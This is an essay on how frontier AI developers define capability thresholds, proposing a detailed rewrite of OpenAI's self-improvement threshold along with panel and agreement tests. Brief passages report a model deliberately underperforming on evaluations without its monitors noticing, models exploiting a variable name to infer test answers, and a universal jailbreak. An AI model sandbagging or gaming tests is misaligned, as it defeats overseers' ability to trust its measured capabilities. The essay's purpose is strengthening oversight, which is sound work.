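The harm a model adds depends on what else is available, whereas a doctor's competence doesn't depend on how many other competent doctors there are. A model that offers only what people can already get elsewhere adds little harm. The open-weight framework makes this argument about models that merely replicate cheap and accessible capabilities, and the argument is hard to dispute for a single release.

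The difficulty is choosing what to compare the model with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis from the research group GovAI, lists several possible baselines, including human performance on the task, the state of the world at an earlier date, and the company's own previous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates pre-AI baselines, which exclude modern AI (for instance by allowing only the technology of 2023), from post-AI baselines, which include the most risk-enabling models already available. Its review of developers' policies found that they don't consistently specify which kind they use.

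With a post-AI baseline, each release raises the level of risk against which the next is judged. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that this could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. Suppose each developer accepts a new model as long as it adds no more than 10% to the risk from the models already available. Even if every developer follows this rule, the risk can reach 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times its original level after ten releases, and nearly 11 times after 25.

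*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. That would help, but if each release is allowed a fixed increase, the total can still grow linearly without limit. A baseline fixed at a date sets a limit because it caps how much help any model can give, compared with what was available at that date, before stronger safeguards are due.

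Competition makes the problem of a moving baseline worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that if companies could also include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. GovAI reports that some companies' policies already let them lower their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Microsoft for considering a model's uplift over currently available tools, including open-weight models, because this ties Microsoft's assessment to how much risk other companies tolerate.

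In exam terms, a developer that uses the newest models as its baseline is grading on a curve. A developer describing the minimally dangerous model can avoid this by following Google DeepMind's approach of writing a fixed baseline into the threshold and considering other companies' models only afterwards.

Anthropic's current policy contains part of such an arrangement. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If the argument that they add little is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Readers can then at least see that the model was dangerous by the fixed standard and that the company had other reasons for proceeding.

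### Exact wording and loose wording

Everything so far points towards longer and more exact descriptions, with separate routes, named users and dated baselines. Exactness has costs of its own.

Developers may try to meet the wording of a threshold without reducing the danger it is meant to limit. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) combined a survey of 166 experts with a public consultation, both from 2024. Some participants in the consultation called thresholds based on training computation easy to game. A developer can stay under such a limit and still build a dangerous model by using more efficient methods. A threshold that describes the dangerous ability is harder to game, because a developer who really removes the ability also removes the danger.

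A model can still narrowly miss a threshold set by an exact figure. Under Anthropic's threshold for automated research, a model that could replace the company's researchers at 5.2 times their cost would fall outside the limit of 5 times. But anyone who knew the model's cost could see how close it was and argue for a higher limit. If the policy required only "competitive costs", they could not tell whether the company had applied it correctly.

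An exact standard may also quickly become hard to test, even if its meaning stays clear. Cotra's figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tests contained few very long tasks and the best models were close to the limit of what the tests could measure. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. The description "completes half of the software tasks that take an expert 12 hours" is as clear as it was before, but evaluators need longer tasks to check it.

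Descriptions can also go out of date. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for models able to replicate themselves and adapt without human help. In 2024 the company turned it into a checkpoint that leads only to further testing and earlier preparation, because it had concluded that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI's first framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed the figure, and Jackson and colleagues know of no explanation. Both changes are easy to notice because the original wording was specific.

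The third drawback is that a detailed public description might guide misuse, since a list of the exact skills that would let a novice finish a weapon would also show novices what to learn. This is a good reason to keep the technical part confidential, as Anthropic did with its list of specific capabilities in 2025, and to show it to outside reviewers. The rest can still be public, because an attacker learns nothing useful from knowing that evaluators use 2023 as the baseline or that the users have three months.

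Anthropic dropped prespecified tests in 2024, chiefly because fixed tests can miss new risks and soon go out of date. These are convincing reasons to keep methods flexible. In the same revision, it gave up testing every three months because the schedule had pushed teams to test often rather than well. Neither change justifies using the word "significantly" in a threshold without explaining it.

Another objection to exactness, from Jackson and colleagues, is that a sharp line treats a model just below it as safe and one just above it as risky. They would prefer a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that evaluators update with new evidence to estimate the risk. This would express doubt better than a verdict does. But the company would still have to choose the probability at which it adds safeguards, which is another line. An examiner can likewise be clear about what competence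 means while doubting whether a candidate has it.

Critics of loose wording worry mostly about who interprets it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary on the February 2026 policy, Williams and Freund write that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it will be "grading its own homework". They also report Anthropic's own explanation that the previous policy gave it a perverse incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because crossing one could require very costly safeguards or even a pause. Loose wording makes that incentive more dangerous, since a company can give in to it without misstating any fact, by reading "significantly" strictly. Williams and Freund are not opposed to flexibility. They expect current frameworks to become unfit for purpose as capabilities grow and think the industry should not settle on one approach too soon.

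The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues also worried about self-judgment. Of 98 statements scored from −2 to 2, the highest-scoring were that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). The lowest-scoring was that AI companies alone should set them (−1.43). Yet 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be quantitative, the largest neutral share for any statement. The survey predates all the models that have come close to a threshold, and its design may have suggested to participants that thresholds are desirable. Still, the answers fit the experience of examiners, who can compare a performance with a good description even when the description contains no numbers.

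The comparison with exams is weakest on who sets the standard. A candidate doesn't write the standard, sit on the panel or approve the cut score, whereas a developer does the equivalent of all three for its own models. Better wording cannot separate those roles. It can only make it easier for an organisation such as METR to show that a company has misapplied its own threshold, if METR can see the evidence.

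## Rewriting a capability threshold as a description of a minimally dangerous model

Exam manuals contain most of what a developer needs to turn a threshold into a description of the weakest model that meets it. The nine-step procedure here is a proposal adapted from exam practice.

1. State what the developer must do once a model crosses the threshold.
2. Choose one route to harm, since each route needs its own description.
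3. Fix who uses the model, with what tools, for how long, and what the model is up against.
4. List what the model does reliably, what it does with help, and what it cannot do.
5. Describe a model just below the threshold in the same terms.
6. Replace degree words with quantities or examples.
7. Name past models as exemplars.
8. Decide what evidence counts, and what happens when it is unclear.
9. Set a date for revising the description.

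OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement is convenient to practise on. It concerns engineering work, so a detailed description would not help anyone plan an attack.

### The threshold and how OpenAI has applied it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI that speeds up AI research. A model is High if its impact matches that of giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", measured against their 2024 baseline. It is Critical if it can fully automate the research. One sign of full automation would be improvements as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's policy is then to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

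Like Anthropic's former AI R&D-4 threshold, the High threshold compares the model with a kind of person whose work the company knows well. The comparison also avoids a problem with Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, where whether a model meets the threshold depends on how much computing power the company has. If experiments wait weeks for a free machine, neither an extra engineer nor a model will speed up research much, so the two can still be compared.

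The threshold's wording is still imprecise. If a model does the work of two engineers for half the researchers and is useless to the rest, the average is one assistant per researcher, but half of them have none. "2024" is also imprecise, because OpenAI released its first reasoning models that year and researchers had better tools in December than in January. The threshold also leaves out supervision, even though an assistant who needs it constantly is much less useful than one who doesn't.

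In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) placed the model below High. OpenAI ran five evaluations, which covered debugging research experiments, writing fast low-level code for the company's own hardware, speeding up the training of a small language model, improving an existing model within five hours on one chip, and data-science competitions. The debugging test used 41 real bugs that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78% of them, below OpenAI's "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached High. The card's text doesn't state that score.

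The threshold is about impact, but all five evaluations measure what the model can do by itself rather than how much more researchers get done with it. To judge impact from the scores, OpenAI relies on its Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders that considers the scores together with everything else it knows and makes what the framework calls a "holistic judgment".

Eleven weeks later OpenAI released two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It rated Astra High and Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI therefore has three recent models near the threshold for a drafter to work from, more than most developers could offer.

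### Consequences and routes

OpenAI lists only one safeguard for a High rating in self-improvement, a set of security controls. It requires the same controls for any model rated High in biology and chemistry, as both GPT-6.2 models are. So on paper, GPT-6.2 Astra's self-improvement rating added no security requirements. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the framework, considers the High threshold for self-improvement low enough, because models below it aren't worrying in this respect. But it expresses a tentative wish that a High rating also triggered safeguards against misaligned models being used inside the company.

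OpenAI also uses the High threshold as an early warning. By the time a model is High, the company wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need for a Critical model. If it fails to notice that a model has crossed the threshold, it loses preparation time. A false alarm does little harm, because the security controls are probably in place already. The drafters should therefore set the threshold fairly low and count unclear cases as crossings. If a High rating triggered a pause in development, a false alarm would stop work needlessly, and the drafters should require stricter numbers for a High rating.

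Drafters who start with the consequence may write whatever description produces the outcome they want. But they will know the consequence anyway, and writing it down at least lets others see what they had in mind.

A model could speed up research by doing engineering work, proposing better experiments, or running a research programme on its own. The word "assistant" suggests engineering, so the rewrite covers only that. It would miss a model that wrote poor code but had excellent ideas, and OpenAI would need another description to cover such a model.

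### Fixing the comparison

The users should be drawn at random from researchers on all the teams. Volunteers would be easier to recruit but are likely to be those who already get the most out of AI tools. A random sample will include some people who dislike the model and use it badly, which lowers its results. Giving everyone four weeks to get used to the model reduces this problem but delays the verdict by a month.

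The description also needs a date for the engineer's tools. An engineer in late 2026 works with AI models all day, so "as useful as an engineer" is a far more demanding standard than it was in 2024. The rewritten threshold therefore compares the model with an engineer who has only the tools OpenAI's staff had on 1 January 2024. Using the start of 2024 instead of the end makes the engineer slightly slower and the threshold slightly easier to reach, which suits an early warning.

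"Mid-career" can become five to ten years of experience. "Highly performant" can become "at the 80th percentile", a figure borrowed from OpenAI's biology tests. On several of them, the indicative threshold is the score of an expert who does better than about 80% of the experts tested. This figure is less reliable when the group is small. OpenAI tested 12 experts for one biology benchmark, and the 80th percentile of 12 people depends on the scores of one or two of them. A company with hundreds of engineers can estimate it more reliably.

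The work should come in assignments of a known size, such as two days of this engineer's time. OpenAI could take them from its 2024 records, which would show how long people took. But a model may have seen the solutions in training. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of known browser flaws, and OpenAI suspects the result is inflated, because in one task the model failed with the flaw it had been given and succeeded with another it remembered. New assignments would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to estimate how long they would have taken in 2024. Engineers could time themselves on a sample without AI tools, though some will be out of practice at working without them.

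### How reliable the assistant has to be

A number for reliability is easy to invent and harder to justify. It helps to work out what a failure costs the researcher.

Suppose an assignment would take the researcher 16 hours, and that explaining it to an assistant, answering questions and checking the result takes 3. If the assistant fails, the researcher does the whole job. With a probability of success *p*, the expected time is

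3 + 16(1 − *p*) hours

A strong human engineer who succeeds nine times in ten cuts this from 16 hours to 4.6, saving 11.4 hours. A model that succeeds eight times in ten saves 9.8 hours, or 86% as much, which is close to the human assistant. One that succeeds half the time saves 5 hours, or 44% as much, and clearly falls short. The rewritten threshold uses eight in ten instead of nine because it is worse for the warning to come too late than too early.

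The calculation also shows that the limit should be on the researcher's attention, which is the scarce resource, rather than on the number of attempts. A model can make 20 attempts at once and discard the bad ones, which no engineer can do, and real users would certainly exploit this. The rewrite therefore allows any number of attempts within two working days but only three hours of the researcher's time. It sets no limit on the cost of running the model, since an assistant that is too expensive this year may be affordable next year, so it could classify a model as High that nobody can yet afford to use.

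Everyone also has to mean the same thing by "help". In OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests of Astra, experts supervised the model for safety and validated the results, but they were not allowed to give it ideas or influence the direction of its research. This answers much of the doubt about how far the model worked alone when it broke into a browser and an operating system. That rule would be unrealistic for a research assistant, because people correct their assistants. The three hours can include corrections, but the researcher may not write any of the code.

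The list of what the model cannot do helps readers picture a model that just meets the threshold. The rewrite states explicitly that a model can cross the threshold with or without these abilities. Otherwise, someone could argue that a model able to choose its own research questions doesn't match the description and so hasn't crossed.

### Exemplars, evidence and doubtful cases

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra above the threshold and GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Astra below it, so the three models can serve as examples for the description. These examples are provisional because OpenAI rated the models under its old wording of the threshold. To confirm them, someone would have to run all three models on the new assignments and record the tools used.

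GPT-6 Astra might fall on the wrong side of the rewritten threshold. Its 78% on the debugging test is very close to eight in ten, and a model that did as well on the whole range of assignments would be a borderline case, which the rewrite counts as a crossing. Astra may not do that well, since debugging is only part of an engineer's job. If it did, the drafters would have to decide whether their line was too low or OpenAI had been too slow to rate a model High. Either answer would be useful, and they could not have asked the question with the original wording.

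The rewritten description uses 50 new assignments as evidence, two for each of 25 researchers. A second engineer, who doesn't know whether a person or a model produced each result, decides whether it is usable. Mixing in a few assignments done by people would show how strict these reviewers are.

A model that really succeeds eight times in ten will average 40 successes out of 50, but by chance it will get 34 or fewer about 3% of the time. The rewrite therefore treats 35 or more successes as a crossing and 34 or fewer as below the line. But a model that really succeeds seven times in ten, and so hasn't crossed, will get at least 35 about 57% of the time. With 200 assignments and the same tolerance for missed crossings, the chance of a false alarm for this model would fall to about 7%, but the work would take the researchers up to 600 hours instead of 150.

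Other rules, such as how to count refusals, also have to be set before anyone sees a score. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra got 63% if refusals counted as failures and 90% if they counted as successes. The indicative threshold was 80%, so whether Astra crossed it depended on how refusals were counted. OpenAI had used the cautious convention in earlier system cards, which makes it less likely that the convention was chosen to suit the outcome. For a research assistant, the same question comes up when a broken tool stops an assignment.

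Reviewers also need to see how the model reached its answers. OpenAI found that some intermediate versions of its models had worked out from a variable's name how many correct answers a protein test contained. Low scores need checking too, since the company reports that Astra can deliberately do badly on an evaluation without its monitors noticing, at least when testers push it to evade them. A simple check is to compare the test score with how the model does in everyday work. If researchers already rely on it for two-day jobs, a score of 20 out of 50 is suspicious.

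Evidence about a model's capabilities may conflict. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, whereas OpenAI's own experts watched it break into a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI rated the model Critical. It had already determined on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, and from then on required monitoring whenever the model used tools. The company estimates that its monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing as the activity it monitors. The framework has no equivalent rule for doubtful cases of self-improvement, only a general promise to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) does separate the evaluations it uses to assess the High level from those that are merely informational, so readers can tell which results were meant to count.

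The revision date is the easiest step to add and to neglect. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model became Critical in any category, but Astra reached that level before the update. A fixed date would not have made the writing faster, but people would have seen that OpenAI missed it. A fixed date also makes it harder to revise a description just as a model approaches the threshold, as Anthropic may appear to have done with its weapons threshold in May 2026. However, a bad description may stay in force for months, so the rewrite allows an earlier revision as long as the old text still applies to models already being tested.

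### The two texts side by side

The right-hand column is an illustration. Its numbers would need evidence that only OpenAI has, and the company has not endorsed any of it.

| Part | OpenAI's wording | Illustrative rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | "The model's impact is equivalent to giving" | Whether researchers can hand engineering assignments to the model and use the results |
| User | "every OpenAI researcher" | 25 researchers drawn at random from all research teams, each with four weeks' experience of the model |
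| Comparison | "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | An engineer with five to ten years' experience, at the 80th percentile of that group |
| Baseline | "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline" | The engineer has only the tools available at OpenAI on 1 January 2024 |
| Tools and time | Empty | The company's standard coding agent and the computing power an engineer would get; two working days; at most three hours of the researcher's time |
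| Does reliably | Empty | Completes 8 in 10 assignments that take the engineer two days, such as finding out why a training run failed or setting up and running a planned experiment |
| Does with help | Empty | Completes about half of the assignments that take the engineer two weeks, if the researcher spends two days on each |
| Cannot do (a crossing does not require these abilities, and having them does not prevent one) | Empty | Choose which questions to study; notice unprompted that an experiment tests the wrong thing; plan and run a full-scale training run |
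| Model just below | Empty | Completes 6 in 10 two-day assignments; often reports success when the work is faulty, so the researcher has to redo much of it |
| Exemplars | Empty | Above: GPT-6.2 Astra. Below: GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. All provisional |
| Evidence | Empty (elsewhere, evaluations and "holistic judgment") | 50 new assignments; the model has crossed if reviewers accept 35 or more, or if there is good reason to think it underperformed |
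| Consequence | Empty (a separate column lists security controls) | The same security controls, and a published account of progress on safeguards for Critical |
| Revision | Empty | 1 December 2027, or earlier if reviewers cannot apply the text |

Only the rows on reliable performance and evidence determine whether a model has crossed the threshold. The rows on help, inabilities and the weaker model are there so that readers picture the same minimally dangerous model, much as the outer columns of the Canadian medical table make the middle one easier to apply.

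The rewrite is about ten times as long as the original and leaves out some cases the original includes. OpenAI's word "impact" would cover a model that transformed research in a way unrelated to two-day assignments, but the rewrite would not. A company could keep the original sentence as a policy definition and use the longer text to apply it, with a duty to explain any case in which the two seem to conflict.

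### Testing whether readers agree

A rewrite should make readers more likely to classify a given model the same way, which is easy to test. Researchers can give readers a page about each of several imaginary models, with its results on the assignments and the help it had. Because all the readers have the same facts, any disagreement must be about what the threshold means.

Suppose twelve readers judge five such profiles under the original text and again under the rewrite. The table below shows their votes, which are invented, and how many of the 66 possible pairs of readers gave the same verdict.

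| Profile | "Crossed" votes, original | Agreeing pairs | "Crossed" votes, rewrite | Agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Completes nearly every assignment | 12 | 66 | 12 | 66 |
| B. Completes 9 in 10, but never suggests an experiment | 9 | 39 | 11 | 55 |
| C. Completes 8 in 10, some with small faults | 7 | 31 | 10 | 46 |
| D. Completes half, but within minutes | 5 | 31 | 2 | 46 |
| E. Answers questions and finishes lines of code | 1 | 55 | 0 | 66 |
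| Total | 34 of 60 | 222 of 330 | 35 of 60 | 279 of 330 |

Under the original text, nine readers voted "crossed" for profile B and three didn't, so 39 of the 66 pairs of readers agree (36 among the nine and 3 among the three). Over all five profiles, 222 of 330 pairs agree, so mean agreement is 0.673. Under the rewrite, mean agreement is 0.845.

Some of this agreement would occur even if the readers voted at random. Fleiss's kappa, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971, corrects for that. It is

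κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

where *P* is mean agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Under the original text, 34 of the 60 votes are "crossed", a share of 0.567. Two votes picked at random are both "crossed" with probability 0.567², or 0.321, and both "not crossed" with probability 0.433², or 0.188, so chance agreement is 0.509. Kappa is (0.673 − 0.509) / (1 − 0.509), or 0.33. Under the rewrite, 35 votes are "crossed", chance agreement is 0.514, and kappa is (0.845 − 0.514) / (1 − 0.514), or 0.68.

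Kappa depends heavily on which profiles the organisers choose. Profiles A and E are easy to classify even with the original text. Without them, kappa is −0.01 for the original, so its readers agree on the close cases no more than they would by chance, and 0.44 for the rewrite. That is still a large improvement, but the rewrite's score of 0.68 with A and E included overstated how well readers agree on the close cases. Test organisers should use mostly close cases and report the votes for each one.

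Five profiles are also too few for a real test, and readers who have judged a profile once will remember it. A better test would randomly assign a separate group of readers to each text and, as with repeat exam panels, recruit people who haven't met the drafters.

The remaining disagreements are worth discussing. The two readers who still reject C may not count an assignment as complete if the result has small faults, and the rewrite should say whether it counts. The two who accept D may think that speed makes up for failures. That view is reasonable if checking a failed result takes five minutes rather than three hours, and in that case the drafters may have misjudged how people use the model.

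### Agreement and the right place for the line

Consistent classification doesn't show that the threshold is in the right place. If the rewrite required success in only two assignments out of ten, readers could apply it just as consistently, but it would classify much weaker models as High. Even a rule unrelated to capability, such as one based only on release date, could produce perfect agreement (a kappa of 1).

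The invented votes suggest that the rewrite hasn't moved the threshold much, because the majority verdict on every profile is the same under both texts. But the majority on C under the original was only seven to five, which is weak evidence of where OpenAI meant the threshold to be. Staying faithful to the original is also only desirable if the original threshold was right.

The best test of an early warning is whether it comes early enough. If the safeguards for a Critical model take nine months to build and models become Critical four months after they become High, then the High threshold is too high, even if people agree closely about it. OpenAI can estimate now how long the safeguards will take. The time between High and Critical is harder to estimate, but the company's records of how its models improve would give some idea, and the drafters should see them before choosing a number like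 eight in ten.

### Who should sit on the panel

For this threshold, the equivalent of an exam panel would include engineers who have supervised mid-career colleagues, researchers who regularly delegate work to people and to models, and evaluators who have tested several models near the threshold. A panel of about 12 would match exam practice. At least half should come from outside OpenAI, including engineers from universities or other firms, because the company's idea of a mid-career engineer may be unusually demanding. For a biological threshold, people who have trained beginners in a laboratory would replace the engineers, and the panel would need to keep part of its work secret.

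The GPT-6 Astra card describes the nearest existing practice. OpenAI chose indicative thresholds for three new biology tests at the Critical level after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it had surveyed 20 for two earlier tests. This is a step towards a panel, but the experts helped choose scores for particular tests rather than describing a model that would only just be Critical, and experts answering a survey can't question one another's reasons. Publishing the spread of their answers would also help, because a threshold of 0.6 is much better supported if all 14 experts chose it than if their answers ranged from 0.3 to 0.9.

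As with exams, a higher authority than the panel should decide how cautious to be. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The board committee could appoint the panel and approve its description before anyone tests a model against it. Company leaders would still decide what to do about a model that crossed the threshold, but they would not choose the description's wording while a release was pending.

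### Conflicts of interest

Employees may own shares in the company or have a project that would be delayed if the model crossed the threshold. An outside evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to get access to the next model, and an engineer from a rival firm might prefer a low threshold. Bias can also favour "crossed" because a High rating advertises the model's ability to do research.

A panel cannot eliminate all this, but it can reduce its effect. Members should declare their interests publicly and give their first judgments separately and in writing, before any discussion. The organisers can then compare employees' judgments with outsiders'. If the employees' average is 9 in 10 and the outsiders' is 7 in 10, the board committee should know that before it approves 8. Employees' knowledge of the work is essential to the discussion, but it may be wise to let only outsiders vote on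 the final number, even though the vote would then draw on less expertise.

The people who apply the description also need protection. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Outsiders who can't tell whether a team exists can't judge its independence, so a description should name the post or committee that applies it.

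The other safeguard is outside testing, but OpenAI's framework provides for independent evaluation of a model's capabilities only if the company considers that a release warrants it. The earlier framework promised independent audits. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* accuses the company of ignoring that commitment and calls the newer wording weaker but more honest. Even when an outside body takes part, its testing may be incomplete. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had only the company's word for it. That case concerned safeguards, but the same thing could easily happen when a model is tested against a capability threshold. The panel,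 or an evaluator it chooses, should have the right to rerun a sample of the assignments on the version of the model that OpenAI intends to use.

### Signs that a rewrite has failed

Some failures will be obvious within weeks. Evaluators may keep having the same argument in new words, such as whether a result with small faults is "usable" rather than whether an assistant is "highly performant". Or nearly every new model may score between 35 and 39 successes, so that the company is deciding almost every case by the rule for doubtful ones and needs more assignments or a different cutoff.

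Readers may agree because they all have the same engineer in mind and ignore the rest of the description, which is hard to notice. To check, the organisers can give another group only the phrase "as useful as a good mid-career engineer". If this group votes the same way, the other dozen rows added nothing, and a shorter description would do.

A description that works well at first can also become outdated. If a company trains its models on assignments like those in the test, scores will rise while researchers still do most of the engineering themselves. Researchers can also hand over nearly all their code to a model that keeps scoring 30 out of 50. In both cases, the scores no longer reflect how much of the work the model can do, and the panel should re-examine the work itself.

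The worst sign that a description is flawed is that its drafters can't accept the result of applying it. If they are sure a model has crossed the threshold but the description places it below, they should record the disagreement, treat the model as High, and then correct the description while keeping the old version visible. They should be much more suspicious when the description places a model above the threshold and the company decides, as a release date approaches, that the description is wrong.
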